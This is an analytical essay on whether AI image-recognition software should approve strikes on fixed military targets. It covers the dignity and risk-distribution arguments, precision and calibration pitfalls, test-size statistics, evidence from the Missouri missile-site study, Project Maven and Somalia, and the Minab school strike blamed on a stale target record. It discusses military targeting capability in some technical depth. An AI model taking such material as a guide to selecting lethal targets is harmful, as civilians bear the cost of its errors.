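Many opponents of autonomous weapons object mainly to those that target people, and are more willing to accept attacks on empty equipment. In 2019 Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, called for a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons. It said that using them against objects "may be justifiable in limited circumstances", but that nobody had yet defined those circumstances. Older rules make a similar distinction, for example between anti-personnel mines and other landmines. Article 36 also objected that profiles based on sex or age could deny civilian men equal protection, a concern that is less relevant when the software classifies buildings.

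The distinction between people and objects is less useful when there are people inside the object. A German army position paper from 2019 raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons meant mainly to attack people, and put those meant for tanks, ships and other objects in a separate category. The organisation Article 36 considers a ban on only anti-personnel autonomous weapons too narrow, citing the ICRC's point that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside or nearby.

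SIPRI (2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that autonomy puts more distance, in time, space and understanding, between a human decision to use force and its consequences. A passage quoted in ICRC (2021) says that ethical concerns are greatest when weapons target people or put civilians at risk, but could also arise when the targets are inhabited military aircraft, vehicles or buildings.

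The concern returns because the dignity and reasons arguments depend on who dies, whatever the sensor was looking for. If software recognises the roof of the headquarters instead of the people under it, the attack still kills them without anyone having considered whether to do so. An earlier ICRC paper, quoted in the same document, suggests that ethical concerns could even limit the use of autonomous weapons against objects, depending on the risk to human life.

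The dignity objection is in some tension with the ICRC's proposed treaty, which would ban an autonomous weapon that targets a lone sentry but could allow one that sinks a warship with 200 sailors aboard. A warship is much easier to identify than a combatant, which is a good practical reason for the difference. But if the sentry's dignity is a reason for the ban, the sailors' dignity should count too. Anyone who relies mainly on dignity should therefore oppose letting software approve attacks on the headquarters or on a crewed air-defence site, even if they accept attacks on empty radars.

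A person can meet part of this objection by choosing the target. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, says the main concern is that the user "does not know or choose the specific target". If an officer picks a headquarters and a missile finds its own way there, the officer knows and chooses the target. If software picks the headquarters from satellite images, the concern remains even though the building is fixed.

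Even an unmanned radar sometimes has people at it. Suppose a maintenance crew spends four hours a week at each radar, or about 2.4 per cent of the time. If a force struck 100 such radars at random times, it would probably find crews at two or three of them. The crews might be soldiers and therefore lawful targets, but nobody would have decided to kill them. A person working from an old image wouldn't know about the crews either, so human approval would help only if somebody checked the site again shortly before the attack.

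### Would fewer errors be enough?

If only the total number of wrongful deaths counts, a force should replace analysts who would wrongly kill 20 people with software that would wrongly kill 10. Sparrow thinks Arkin's case for delegation depends on this view. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues more broadly that there are strong moral reasons to develop autonomous weapons, and that the arguments for a ban have to outweigh them.

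Others think it also matters how errors arise. Sparrow points out that nobody can excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that other soldiers usually kill three. People can refrain from such killings, so he thinks it is reasonable to demand perfection of them, even if they seldom achieve it. This is a good answer to anyone who would excuse a careless force because its rivals are worse. It is less persuasive as an objection to a carefully tested recognition system, because the dispute is partly over whether using one would be negligent. Careful analysts also make honest mistakes, and an army that knows their error rate still relies on them.

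The distribution of risk matters too. Simpson and Müller discuss an example in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. That leaves only 11 expected deaths, but a million people face five times their original risk. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable, because the safety of the majority doesn't justify the extra risk to the rest.

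Their test for autonomous weapons is that the enemy's noncombatants must face less risk than they would from human forces, and as little as technology allows. It doesn't matter that the attacker's own soldiers gain even more safety. For fixed targets, the test would rule out software that made most civilians safer but, by mistaking water-treatment plants for missile sites, put the people there in more danger than human analysts would have.

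The feasibility condition is harder to meet. If a force has time for both a person and a machine to check each site, and this leads to fewer wrongful deaths than using the machine alone, then delegation isn't justified just because the machine outperforms human analysts. Supporters would have to show that removing the person makes the process no more dangerous.

Some writers appeal to the preferences of the people at risk. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. He doesn't think such a preference would justify autonomous weapons, because civilians who must choose between two ways of being put in danger have not freely consented to either.

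Somebody also has to answer for the errors, and a single strike may not show whether the software was acceptable. Simpson and Müller compare this with mefloquine, an anti-malarial drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations don't prove that the drug is below standard, because regulators have to know how often they occur among everyone who takes it. Regulators approve the drug as a type instead of judging each dose, and armed forces could approve recognition software in the same way. But a drug regulator normally protects its own public, whereas a military regulator would work for the attacking state and the people at risk would live in the enemy's country. The military regulator would also need an honest count of wrongful strikes, which armed forces have often failed to produce.

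Software errors tend to cluster, which matters more when authorities approve a whole type of target. Suppose analysts reviewing 1,000 sites would make 20 unrelated mistakes, while the software has a 90 per cent chance of making none and a 10 per cent chance of misreading a common design and making 100. The software would average 10 mistakes, so if each mistake did the same harm, someone who counts expected deaths would choose it. Someone who thinks 100 related disasters are more than ten times as bad as 20 separate ones might reasonably refuse.

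Engineers can also correct a shared flaw in every copy of the software once they find it, but this helps only if they find it before the remaining attacks take place. A force that strikes 100 sites in one night can't learn from its first mistake. If the targets are fixed, it could instead attack a few, check the results and then continue. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure, and the possibility of repeated errors is a good reason to look beyond average reliability.

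A lower error rate therefore does more to justify letting AI decide to attack the radar than the headquarters. At the radar, nearly all the moral risk comes from mistakes and unexpected visitors. If the software reduced that risk and spread the remainder fairly, and somebody was answerable for it, there would be little to object to. At the headquarters, a correct strike still kills 40 people whom nobody has considered. People who accept the dignity or reasons argument would want a large reduction in errors to outweigh this, and some would think no reduction was enough.

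### Whether a narrow permission would stay narrow

Even someone who sees nothing wrong with software approving a strike on an empty radar might support a general ban, because permission for a few target types could gradually extend to others. Once a force has collected the images, built the database and come to trust the results, it can add another type with little extra work. It might begin with unmanned radars, then add crewed ones, headquarters and ammunition stores. Each addition would seem a small step from the last, and the list might be secret.

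An American programme manager assured Sparrow (2007) that a human operator would approve any use of lethal force, but Sparrow expected armed forces to drop this requirement eventually. He argued that people are slow, that communication links to them are easy to attack, and that once one country does without human approval, others have a strong incentive to follow. He also describes a single American weapon, then under development, that was meant to search for missile defences, surface-to-air missile systems and armoured vehicles.

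Nineteen years later, the Pentagon still says that people make lethal decisions, but its directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. People may also have less time for each decision now, and a force that approves thousands of targets in a few weeks has less reason to keep a separate list for software.

Defensive weapons provide the best evidence that limits can last. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on an expert meeting that discussed C-RAM, an American system that protects bases by shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Commanders switch it on for limited periods and can stop it at any time. Its computer receives updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its rounds self-destruct to reduce the danger if they miss. A speaker said there had been no reported incidents of collateral damage in 11 years.

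Other systems discussed at the meeting have kept similarly narrow tasks. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, fires at an incoming munition only if its computer calculates that the munition will hit the vehicle. Israel's Iron Dome intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets, though it sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Armed forces can therefore use autonomous weapons for years without extending them to every kind of target.

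But the task itself helped keep these systems narrow. An incoming rocket moves in a distinctive way and leaves only seconds to respond, and software designed to intercept it would be of little use for choosing buildings to attack. Recognition software for satellite images isn't limited by its task in this way. Not all defensive weapons have been confined to objects, either. Participants at the meeting also discussed Sentry Tech, an automated gun system for guarding sites and borders that is designed for use against people.

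The case for a ban is strongest when delegation offers only a small benefit, which may be true of fixed targets because people usually have time to judge them. Suppose letting software approve attacks on radars would prevent 5 wrongful strikes in a war, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the permission would be extended to warehouses and offices and cause 100 more. That is an expected 10 additional wrongful strikes, twice the number prevented, so even someone who cared only about the total number of wrongful strikes would support the ban. If the chance of extension were below 5 per cent, the same person would oppose it. Nobody knows the real chance, but a published list of permitted targets that only the legislature could extend would probably lower it.

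## Is automated recognition more accurate than human analysts?

The case for delegation depends on software making fewer mistakes than trained analysts about the same fixed targets. The published comparisons don't show this. In a study of Chinese missile sites, people searching with the help of a neural network were about as accurate as those without it, but about 81 times faster. In Pentagon data published in 2024, human analysts identified objects much more accurately than Maven. An experimental Air Force model that seemed to be right 90 per cent of the time was right about 25 per cent of the time when conditions changed. These results are between two and nine years old, and a system built today might do much better. To find out, a force would have to compare it with people doing the same task, using a large enough set of relevant images.

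### How a network finds a missile site

A satellite image of a whole province has too many pixels for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into small overlapping squares called tiles. The networks in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) accept tiles up to 227 pixels wide. At one metre per pixel, the widest tiles are about 227 metres across, enough for most launch sites.

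These were convolutional neural networks, which pass each tile through many layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers that the software slides across the tile, calculating at each position how closely the pixels match the filter's pattern. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers combine these responses into curves and roads, then into something like a ring of launch pads around a central radar. The last layer turns the result into a score for each possible label.

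The software, rather than a person, sets the filters during training. It compares the network's score for each tile with a human-supplied label, then adjusts the numbers in the filters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the tiles overlap, a single site usually sets off several detections, which the software groups into one candidate location.

A network of this kind labels a whole tile. Other networks, called object detectors, also mark where an object lies. *You Only Look Twice* (2018) describes a detector for satellite images that can locate objects as small as about five pixels across. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) compares several detectors and reports scores from 0.2 to 0.8 for locating vehicles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detectors should score higher on missile sites, which are much larger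 than vehicles and have a more distinctive layout. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday et al., 2020) describes a search that improved when software also looked for a site's parts separately and combined the results.

### Why a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false detections

Recall is the share of real sites that the software finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real sites. The false-positive rate is the share of non-sites that it wrongly labels as sites. When real sites are rare, software can have a very low false-positive rate but still have very poor precision.

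Suppose a force searches a million tiles, of which 100 contain a missile site. Software with 95 per cent recall finds 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, it also labels about 1,000 of the other 999,900 tiles as missile sites. Only 95 of its 1,095 detections are then correct, a precision of less than 9 per cent. A force that attacked every detection would hit more than ten wrong places for each real site, even though the software labelled 99.9 per cent of the tiles correctly. Software that labelled every tile as empty would have a higher overall accuracy, 99.99 per cent, without finding any of the sites.

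Supporters of delegation have in mind the easier task of confirming targets that analysts have already found. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 950 real missile sites and 50 look-alikes, such as water-treatment plants that an analyst mislabelled. If the software confirms 95 per cent of the real sites (about 902) and 60 per cent of the look-alikes (30), about 3 per cent of the confirmed targets are wrong.

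Without the software, 5 per cent of the list would have been wrong. It removes 20 of the 50 look-alikes but also rejects about 48 real sites. The software is a useful veto, but most of the final list's accuracy comes from the analysts who compiled it.

A pass rate of 60 per cent on look-alikes is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, because the lower figure is an average over ordinary ground, mostly fields, forest and houses. The look-alikes are on the list because they resembled missile sites closely enough to mislead an analyst. If the software was trained on similar analysts' labels, it may repeat their mistakes. If it confirmed only 5 per cent of the look-alikes, about 0.3 per cent of the confirmed targets would be wrong. For anyone thinking of delegating the attack decision, the pass rate on look-alikes matters more than any average over random images. The example leaves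 out sites with outdated records, which the software may confirm because the structures haven't changed.

### The Missouri search for missile sites

The study by Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri covers the targets most like those in dispute. They began with a public list of surface-to-air missile sites around the world. Reviewers looked at a satellite image of each site, corrected its position and kept it if they could recognise a pattern of launch areas and related features. More experienced analysts then checked the results, which left 2,570 sites. The researchers dropped 361 of these because the launch pads didn't fit inside an image tile.

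The networks for the Chinese search were trained and tested with fewer than 100 examples of Chinese sites. The best network averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on the Chinese data. A related Missouri thesis, *Application of deep convolutional neural networks to automatic feature/object detection*, reports 96.4 per cent for the worldwide collection.

The researchers then ran the network on about 19.6 million tiles from south-eastern China. It marked about 9,300 of them as possible missile sites, fewer than 1 in 2,000. Grouping the detections produced about 2,100 candidate locations, which covered 0.15 per cent of the land. Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. An ordinary visual search of an equal area, about 88,640 square kilometres, took roughly 57 hours, or 81 times as long.

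Both methods had an F1 score of about 90 per cent. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 of 90 per cent could mean that a search found every site but 18 per cent of its detections were false, or that it missed 18 per cent of the sites and made no false detections. These results may be equally good for an analyst compiling a map, but if a commander attacks whatever the search finds, only the false detections lead to wrongful strikes.

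The result is good evidence for giving analysts a network to search with, but weak evidence for letting the network decide, because a person made the final judgement in both of the methods that scored 90 per cent. The researchers had fewer than 100 examples from China, so most of the 2,100 candidates were presumably not missile sites, and people had to reject them. If the reviewers looked at every candidate, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so many of the network's mistakes must have been obvious even to beginners.

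How the researchers labelled the images also limits any comparison with experts. A site counted as real if people judged it real from the image, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with those people. A network could match them perfectly, but this kind of test could never show that it was better. For that, researchers would need evidence from outside the image, such as a visit to the site or a later admission by the government that built it.

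Marcum and colleagues also point out that one image often can't show whether a site is active, inactive or long abandoned. Crews routinely move the launchers between sites, take them on exercises or store them in nearby buildings. The researchers therefore counted both active and inactive sites as correct. A network could get a perfect score on their data and still approve an attack on empty launch pads, which may offer no military advantage.

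### Tests by the American armed forces

The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises tested targeting from satellite images on a large scale. The XVIII Airborne Corps used the software behind Project Maven on these images instead of drone video. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* describes the fourth exercise, in 2021, which covered thousands of potential targets across some 7,200 square kilometres of training ranges between Virginia and Georgia. F-35s were due to drop two live bombs on range targets that an AI tool had selected.

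Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, a fire support officer in the corps, said that in an earlier trial his team had set out to count how many targets it could find in an hour, but decided that the better measure was "how many decisions we could make in an hour". The team made so many that older computer systems crashed. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the corps later used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. These are large savings in time and staff, but they don't show how many of the decisions were right. A bomb that hits the intended object on a range shows that the link from image to aircraft works, but not how often the software would choose a wrong object in a country full of civilian buildings.

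A 2024 Bloomberg report that drew on Pentagon data gave accuracy figures for human analysts and Maven. According to Air Force Times, the analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Poor images are harder for people too, so a fair comparison would use analysts' accuracy on the same images, not their overall rate.

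The two overall rates are the most direct evidence against the claim that machines recognise targets better, but they are averages over many kinds of object, and a large fixed radar may be much easier to identify than most. The rates also don't distinguish missed objects from mislabelled ones. If most of Maven's failures were misses, letting it approve attacks would cause fewer wrongful strikes than the 40 per cent suggests.

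Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator because of the risk to civilians.

The Air Force result is a clearer warning about relying on a single test. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in ideal conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, its developers trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, although it still reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the missile as surface-to-surface, but this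 difference doesn't affect the main finding.

Simpson called this "brittle AI", meaning an algorithm that can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. According to Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited by Fudzilla, software trained mostly on images from one kind of sensor or one vantage point does badly with others. Developers of driverless cars can collect more data, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead images and little else.

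Fixed targets partly avoid this problem, because the software would use overhead images. But most existing images will date from peacetime. During a war, the site may have smoke, damage or hastily built defences, and the training data may include few examples of these.

### Newer kinds of model

The Missouri networks learned to recognise missile sites from a small set of labelled examples. Engineers can now start with a geospatial foundation model, a network that has already learned general features of the Earth's surface from a very large number of satellite images, and adapt it with a few labelled missile sites. Most of the satellite images need no labels, because the model can learn by filling in hidden parts of them. This approach should help most with target types that have few known examples. A model trained on many seasons, regions and sensors may also be less likely to fail when one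 of them changes.

Vision-language models learn from images and text together, so an analyst can ask one what a building is and what stands beside it. Such a model could compare a new image with the description in a target file and point out a playground that the file doesn't mention. Military systems already combine large language models with computer vision. Manson told Hendrix that Maven uses both, and that its language models include Anthropic's Claude.

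Both kinds of model make the older percentages a poor guide to what a new system could do. A new system could exceed the 98.2 per cent accuracy of a 2017 network, and Maven's 60 per cent doesn't describe whatever version the Pentagon uses now. But a high score on a public set of satellite images wouldn't establish that a system is more accurate than human analysts, because most such images show ordinary land and buildings, not disguised military sites or civilian plants that resemble military ones. Vision-language models also bring a new risk. If the prompt mentions that the file lists a site as a missile base, the model may be more likely to identify it as one.

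Newer systems may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Breaking Defense (2025) reports on an Air Force trial in which AI drew up plans of attack. Its errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, were subtle enough that a person would need expertise to catch them. An officer involved expected later versions to make fewer errors, but said a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". The trial tested planning rather than recognition, but a plausible wrong answer would be just as difficult to catch in a target file.

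A fair test of a 2026 system would give it and trained analysts the same sites, from a region that neither had worked on before. The sites should include inactive bases and civilian look-alikes, and researchers should count wrongful approvals separately from missed targets. The analysts should also have the time and other intelligence they would have at work, because showing them one image for a few seconds would make the software look better than it is.

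### When a confidence score is misleading

Researchers measure calibration by grouping a system's answers by confidence score and checking how many in each group are correct. Of every 100 answers the Air Force model gave with 90 per cent confidence, only about 25 would have been right.

A well-calibrated system can become badly overconfident when it moves to a new task, because its confidence scores depend on how common targets were in the test. Suppose engineers test the software on a set of images, half of which show missile sites, and find that a certain result is 99 times as common for real sites as for other places. In that set, 99 per cent of the places with this result are real sites, so 99 per cent is the correct confidence. If the force then searches an area where only 1 tile in 10,000 contains a site, the software will still report 99 per cent for a tile with this result, but the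 odds that the tile contains a site are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how rare targets are in the new area, though often they will only have an estimate.

A score can also be high because the correct label isn't among the options. Many classifiers convert their results into percentages that add up to 100 across the labels they were trained on. If the only labels are "missile site", "radar" and "open ground", a sewage works with a ring of round tanks must still get one of the three, and "missile site" may get 97 per cent because the other two fit even less well. Engineers can add a label for other structures, but they can't collect examples of everything that might appear in a satellite image.

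Abstention can reduce mistakes without removing them. Suppose software without a threshold would mislabel 40 of 1,000 listed sites. With a threshold, it decides 800 of them, mislabels 4 (0.5 per cent), and refers the other 200 to analysts. If these are difficult for people too and the analysts get 20 wrong, the whole process makes 24 mistakes, an error rate of 2.4 per cent. That is better than letting the software decide everything, but the 0.5 per cent figure excludes the hardest fifth of the cases.

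A confidence threshold works only if the software's mistakes tend to have low confidence scores. If the Air Force model had approved every target with a confidence above 85 per cent, about three in four of its approvals would have been wrong. A better design would also refer a case to a person, whatever the software's confidence, if the image's angle, sensor, season or resolution fell outside the range that engineers had tested. This check would probably have caught the change of angle in the Air Force test, but it would be less effective against an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary image.

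Deliberate deception is harder to guard against. Armed forces have long used camouflage and decoys built to resemble real targets, so a high recognition score may show only that an object looks like a target. Enemies also adapt, so an error rate measured on undisturbed peacetime images may not hold for long once a war begins. Decoys fool people too, but unlike software that works from images alone, an analyst can look for other kinds of evidence, such as whether anyone has ever delivered supplies to the site.

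### How many tests a very low error rate requires

Supporters might say they would delegate only to a system that is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires about 3,000 tests without an error.

If a system's true error rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 0.1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes 2,995 tests if it makes no mistakes, or about 4,700 if it makes one. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free tests needed for this level of confidence is 3 divided by the error rate.

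The tests also have to be independent. Suppose engineers have 3,000 images of civilian plants that resemble missile sites, but the images show only 60 plants, each photographed 50 times. If the software correctly rejects a plant in one photograph, it will probably do so in the others, so the evidence may be worth little more than 60 tests. Even if the software made no errors in 60 tests, its true error rate could be almost 5 per cent.

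For some targets, the world doesn't contain enough examples to test the software thoroughly. Surface-to-air missile sites are among the most common fixed military installations, yet the Missouri team's worldwide collection contained only 2,570. If the software were tested on 100 sites from a single country and got every one right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Testing for wrongful approvals is harder still, because it requires thousands of different civilian places that look like the target, and nobody keeps a list of these. Engineers could make artificial images, but they would then have to show that the software performs equally well on real ones.

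Showing that software is better than people also takes many cases. Suppose analysts are wrong about 2 per cent of sites and the software about 1 per cent. Researchers who gave each a separate set of about 2,300 sites would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They could use fewer sites if both judged the same ones. A trial with only 50 sites would provide almost no evidence about which was safer.

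Supporters of automated recognition can't establish a very low error rate with a few impressive demonstrations. But an analyst who claimed an error rate below 0.1 per cent would need the same 3,000 tests, and armed forces seldom measure their analysts this way, so the figures are no reason to trust people more by default.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Tests leave out much of what happens in a war, so researchers have also studied whether civilian harm changed after a force began using AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) does this for American strikes in Somalia. Shabibi carried out the study for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and The Intercept published it in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

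According to Manson's book on Maven, the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The data came from Airwars' own records, which The Intercept (2020) describes as a combination of American military statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and internal documents that journalists obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

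| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike. Shabibi considers the increase in strikes consistent with Maven's aims, which include finding more targets and attacking them faster. People who want a human decision on every attack fear such an increase.

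The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the strikes were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Other changes could explain much of the rise. On 30 March 2017, months before Maven arrived, news broke that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack. In The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, a former commander of US special operations forces in Africa says the earlier standard of "near certainty" had required more evidence before a strike. Shabibi adds that lower-ranking officers gained authority to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

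The timing supports this explanation. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. So strikes were already increasing before Maven could have had any effect. Up to half of the strikes in Shabibi's "before" period may also have taken place under the looser rules, though Amnesty and Airwars count strikes differently. Comparing April to November 2017 with the period after Maven's arrival would better separate the software's effect from that of the rules, but it would include even fewer strikes.

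The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the American campaign has killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, counting only the incidents with the best evidence, while US forces have confirmed 5 deaths. Some of the recorded strikes may not have been American. According to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, Airwars lists both strikes the United States has acknowledged and strikes others attribute to it, and a more recent apparent surge probably included attacks by other countries.

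Above all, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 may not have involved Maven, and without that information nobody can compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's part in civilian harm across many cases. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven made targeting worse.

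They also have limited bearing on fixed targets, because much of the campaign consisted of drone strikes and raids against insurgents. Early versions of Maven were poor at the recognition these attacks required. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Maven may have had less difficulty in Somalia, since developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

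A case from Syria shows how civilians can die even when the recognition is correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle but the commander misidentified the people in it.

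## Does a fixed target remain what the records say it is?

Recognition software can label a structure correctly and still approve an attack on the wrong target, because people can change a structure's use without changing how it looks. A Titan II missile silo south of Tucson, Arizona, which the US Air Force retired in the 1980s, is now a museum that still contains a missile, without fuel or a warhead. A perfect recognition system would label the site a missile silo, and an attack based on that label would kill tourists.

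Stale data are records that were once correct but no longer describe the site. Records can go stale even while the coordinates stay accurate. The owner may convert the building, as at the silo. Different people may move in without altering it, for example when families shelter in an abandoned barracks. Or the site may stay unchanged while a town grows up to its fence, so an attack that once would have endangered only soldiers would now kill the people living next to it.

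### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and lessons had begun. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

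Accounts of the attack differ on the number of munitions. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission found that two munitions hit the school, the second on the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* also counts two missiles, but Just Security counts three. The UN investigators found seven detonation points across the school and the base together. The counts probably differ because some cover only the school building and others include the land around it.

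The number of dead is also uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* repeats that figure but adds that Minab's prosecutor later listed 156. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) also gives 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes a slightly different list to the prosecutor, with seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. It also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The three children beyond the 120 listed may not have been pupils.

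The early announcements were less reliable. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that on 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, then gave a breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. Some reports called the site a girls' school, although the later lists include more boys than girls. The figure of 156 or 157 has the most detailed support.

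### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times reports that commercial satellite images show the new walls and entrances in place by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

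The Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command used that code to create coordinates for the strike and didn't check it against current images.

An American analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 and wrote a note about it, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting. The Los Angeles Times credits this detail to a Bloomberg report from June. Anyone who looked up the site in the main database would presumably have found the old classification and no sign that a colleague had questioned it.

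Pentagon investigators also found that outdated imagery contributed to the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The article doesn't give the date of the imagery, which would help explain the mistake. An image from before the separation would have been about ten years old by the time of the strike and would have shown a single compound, so even the most careful analyst could not have detected the error from it. If the planners had an image from 2018 or later, somebody must have overlooked a visible playground.

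Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times about several missed chances. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but before the war with Iran they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

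Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in a target's file, but couldn't explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the newspaper that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract provides.

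This differs from automation bias, because Maven may never have indicated whether the record was current. The staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the record had passed a check, but no such check existed.

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing such harm, cutting several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. The officials also blamed a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. A review by the specialists was routine but not mandatory, and normally included mapping the civilians around a target. The officials didn't know whether one would have raised doubts about Minab.

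Since the strike, Palantir has added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tool had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how well it works without knowing how many outdated records it missed.

### What officials have confirmed

Most of this account of the causes comes from people who spoke anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. The Straits Times credits similar findings to a Bloomberg investigation, and the Los Angeles Times article appears to draw on the same reporting, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The evidence for the physical changes to the school is stronger, because anyone can check them in commercial satellite images.

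American officials have confirmed very little in public. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told members of Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR has confirmed that a preliminary internal inquiry found the United States responsible.

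According to Just Security, officials also initially thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error. The anonymous sources later blamed over-reliance on AI. Both could be right, since Maven may have had no part in creating the false classification even if staff wrongly relied on it to catch such errors.

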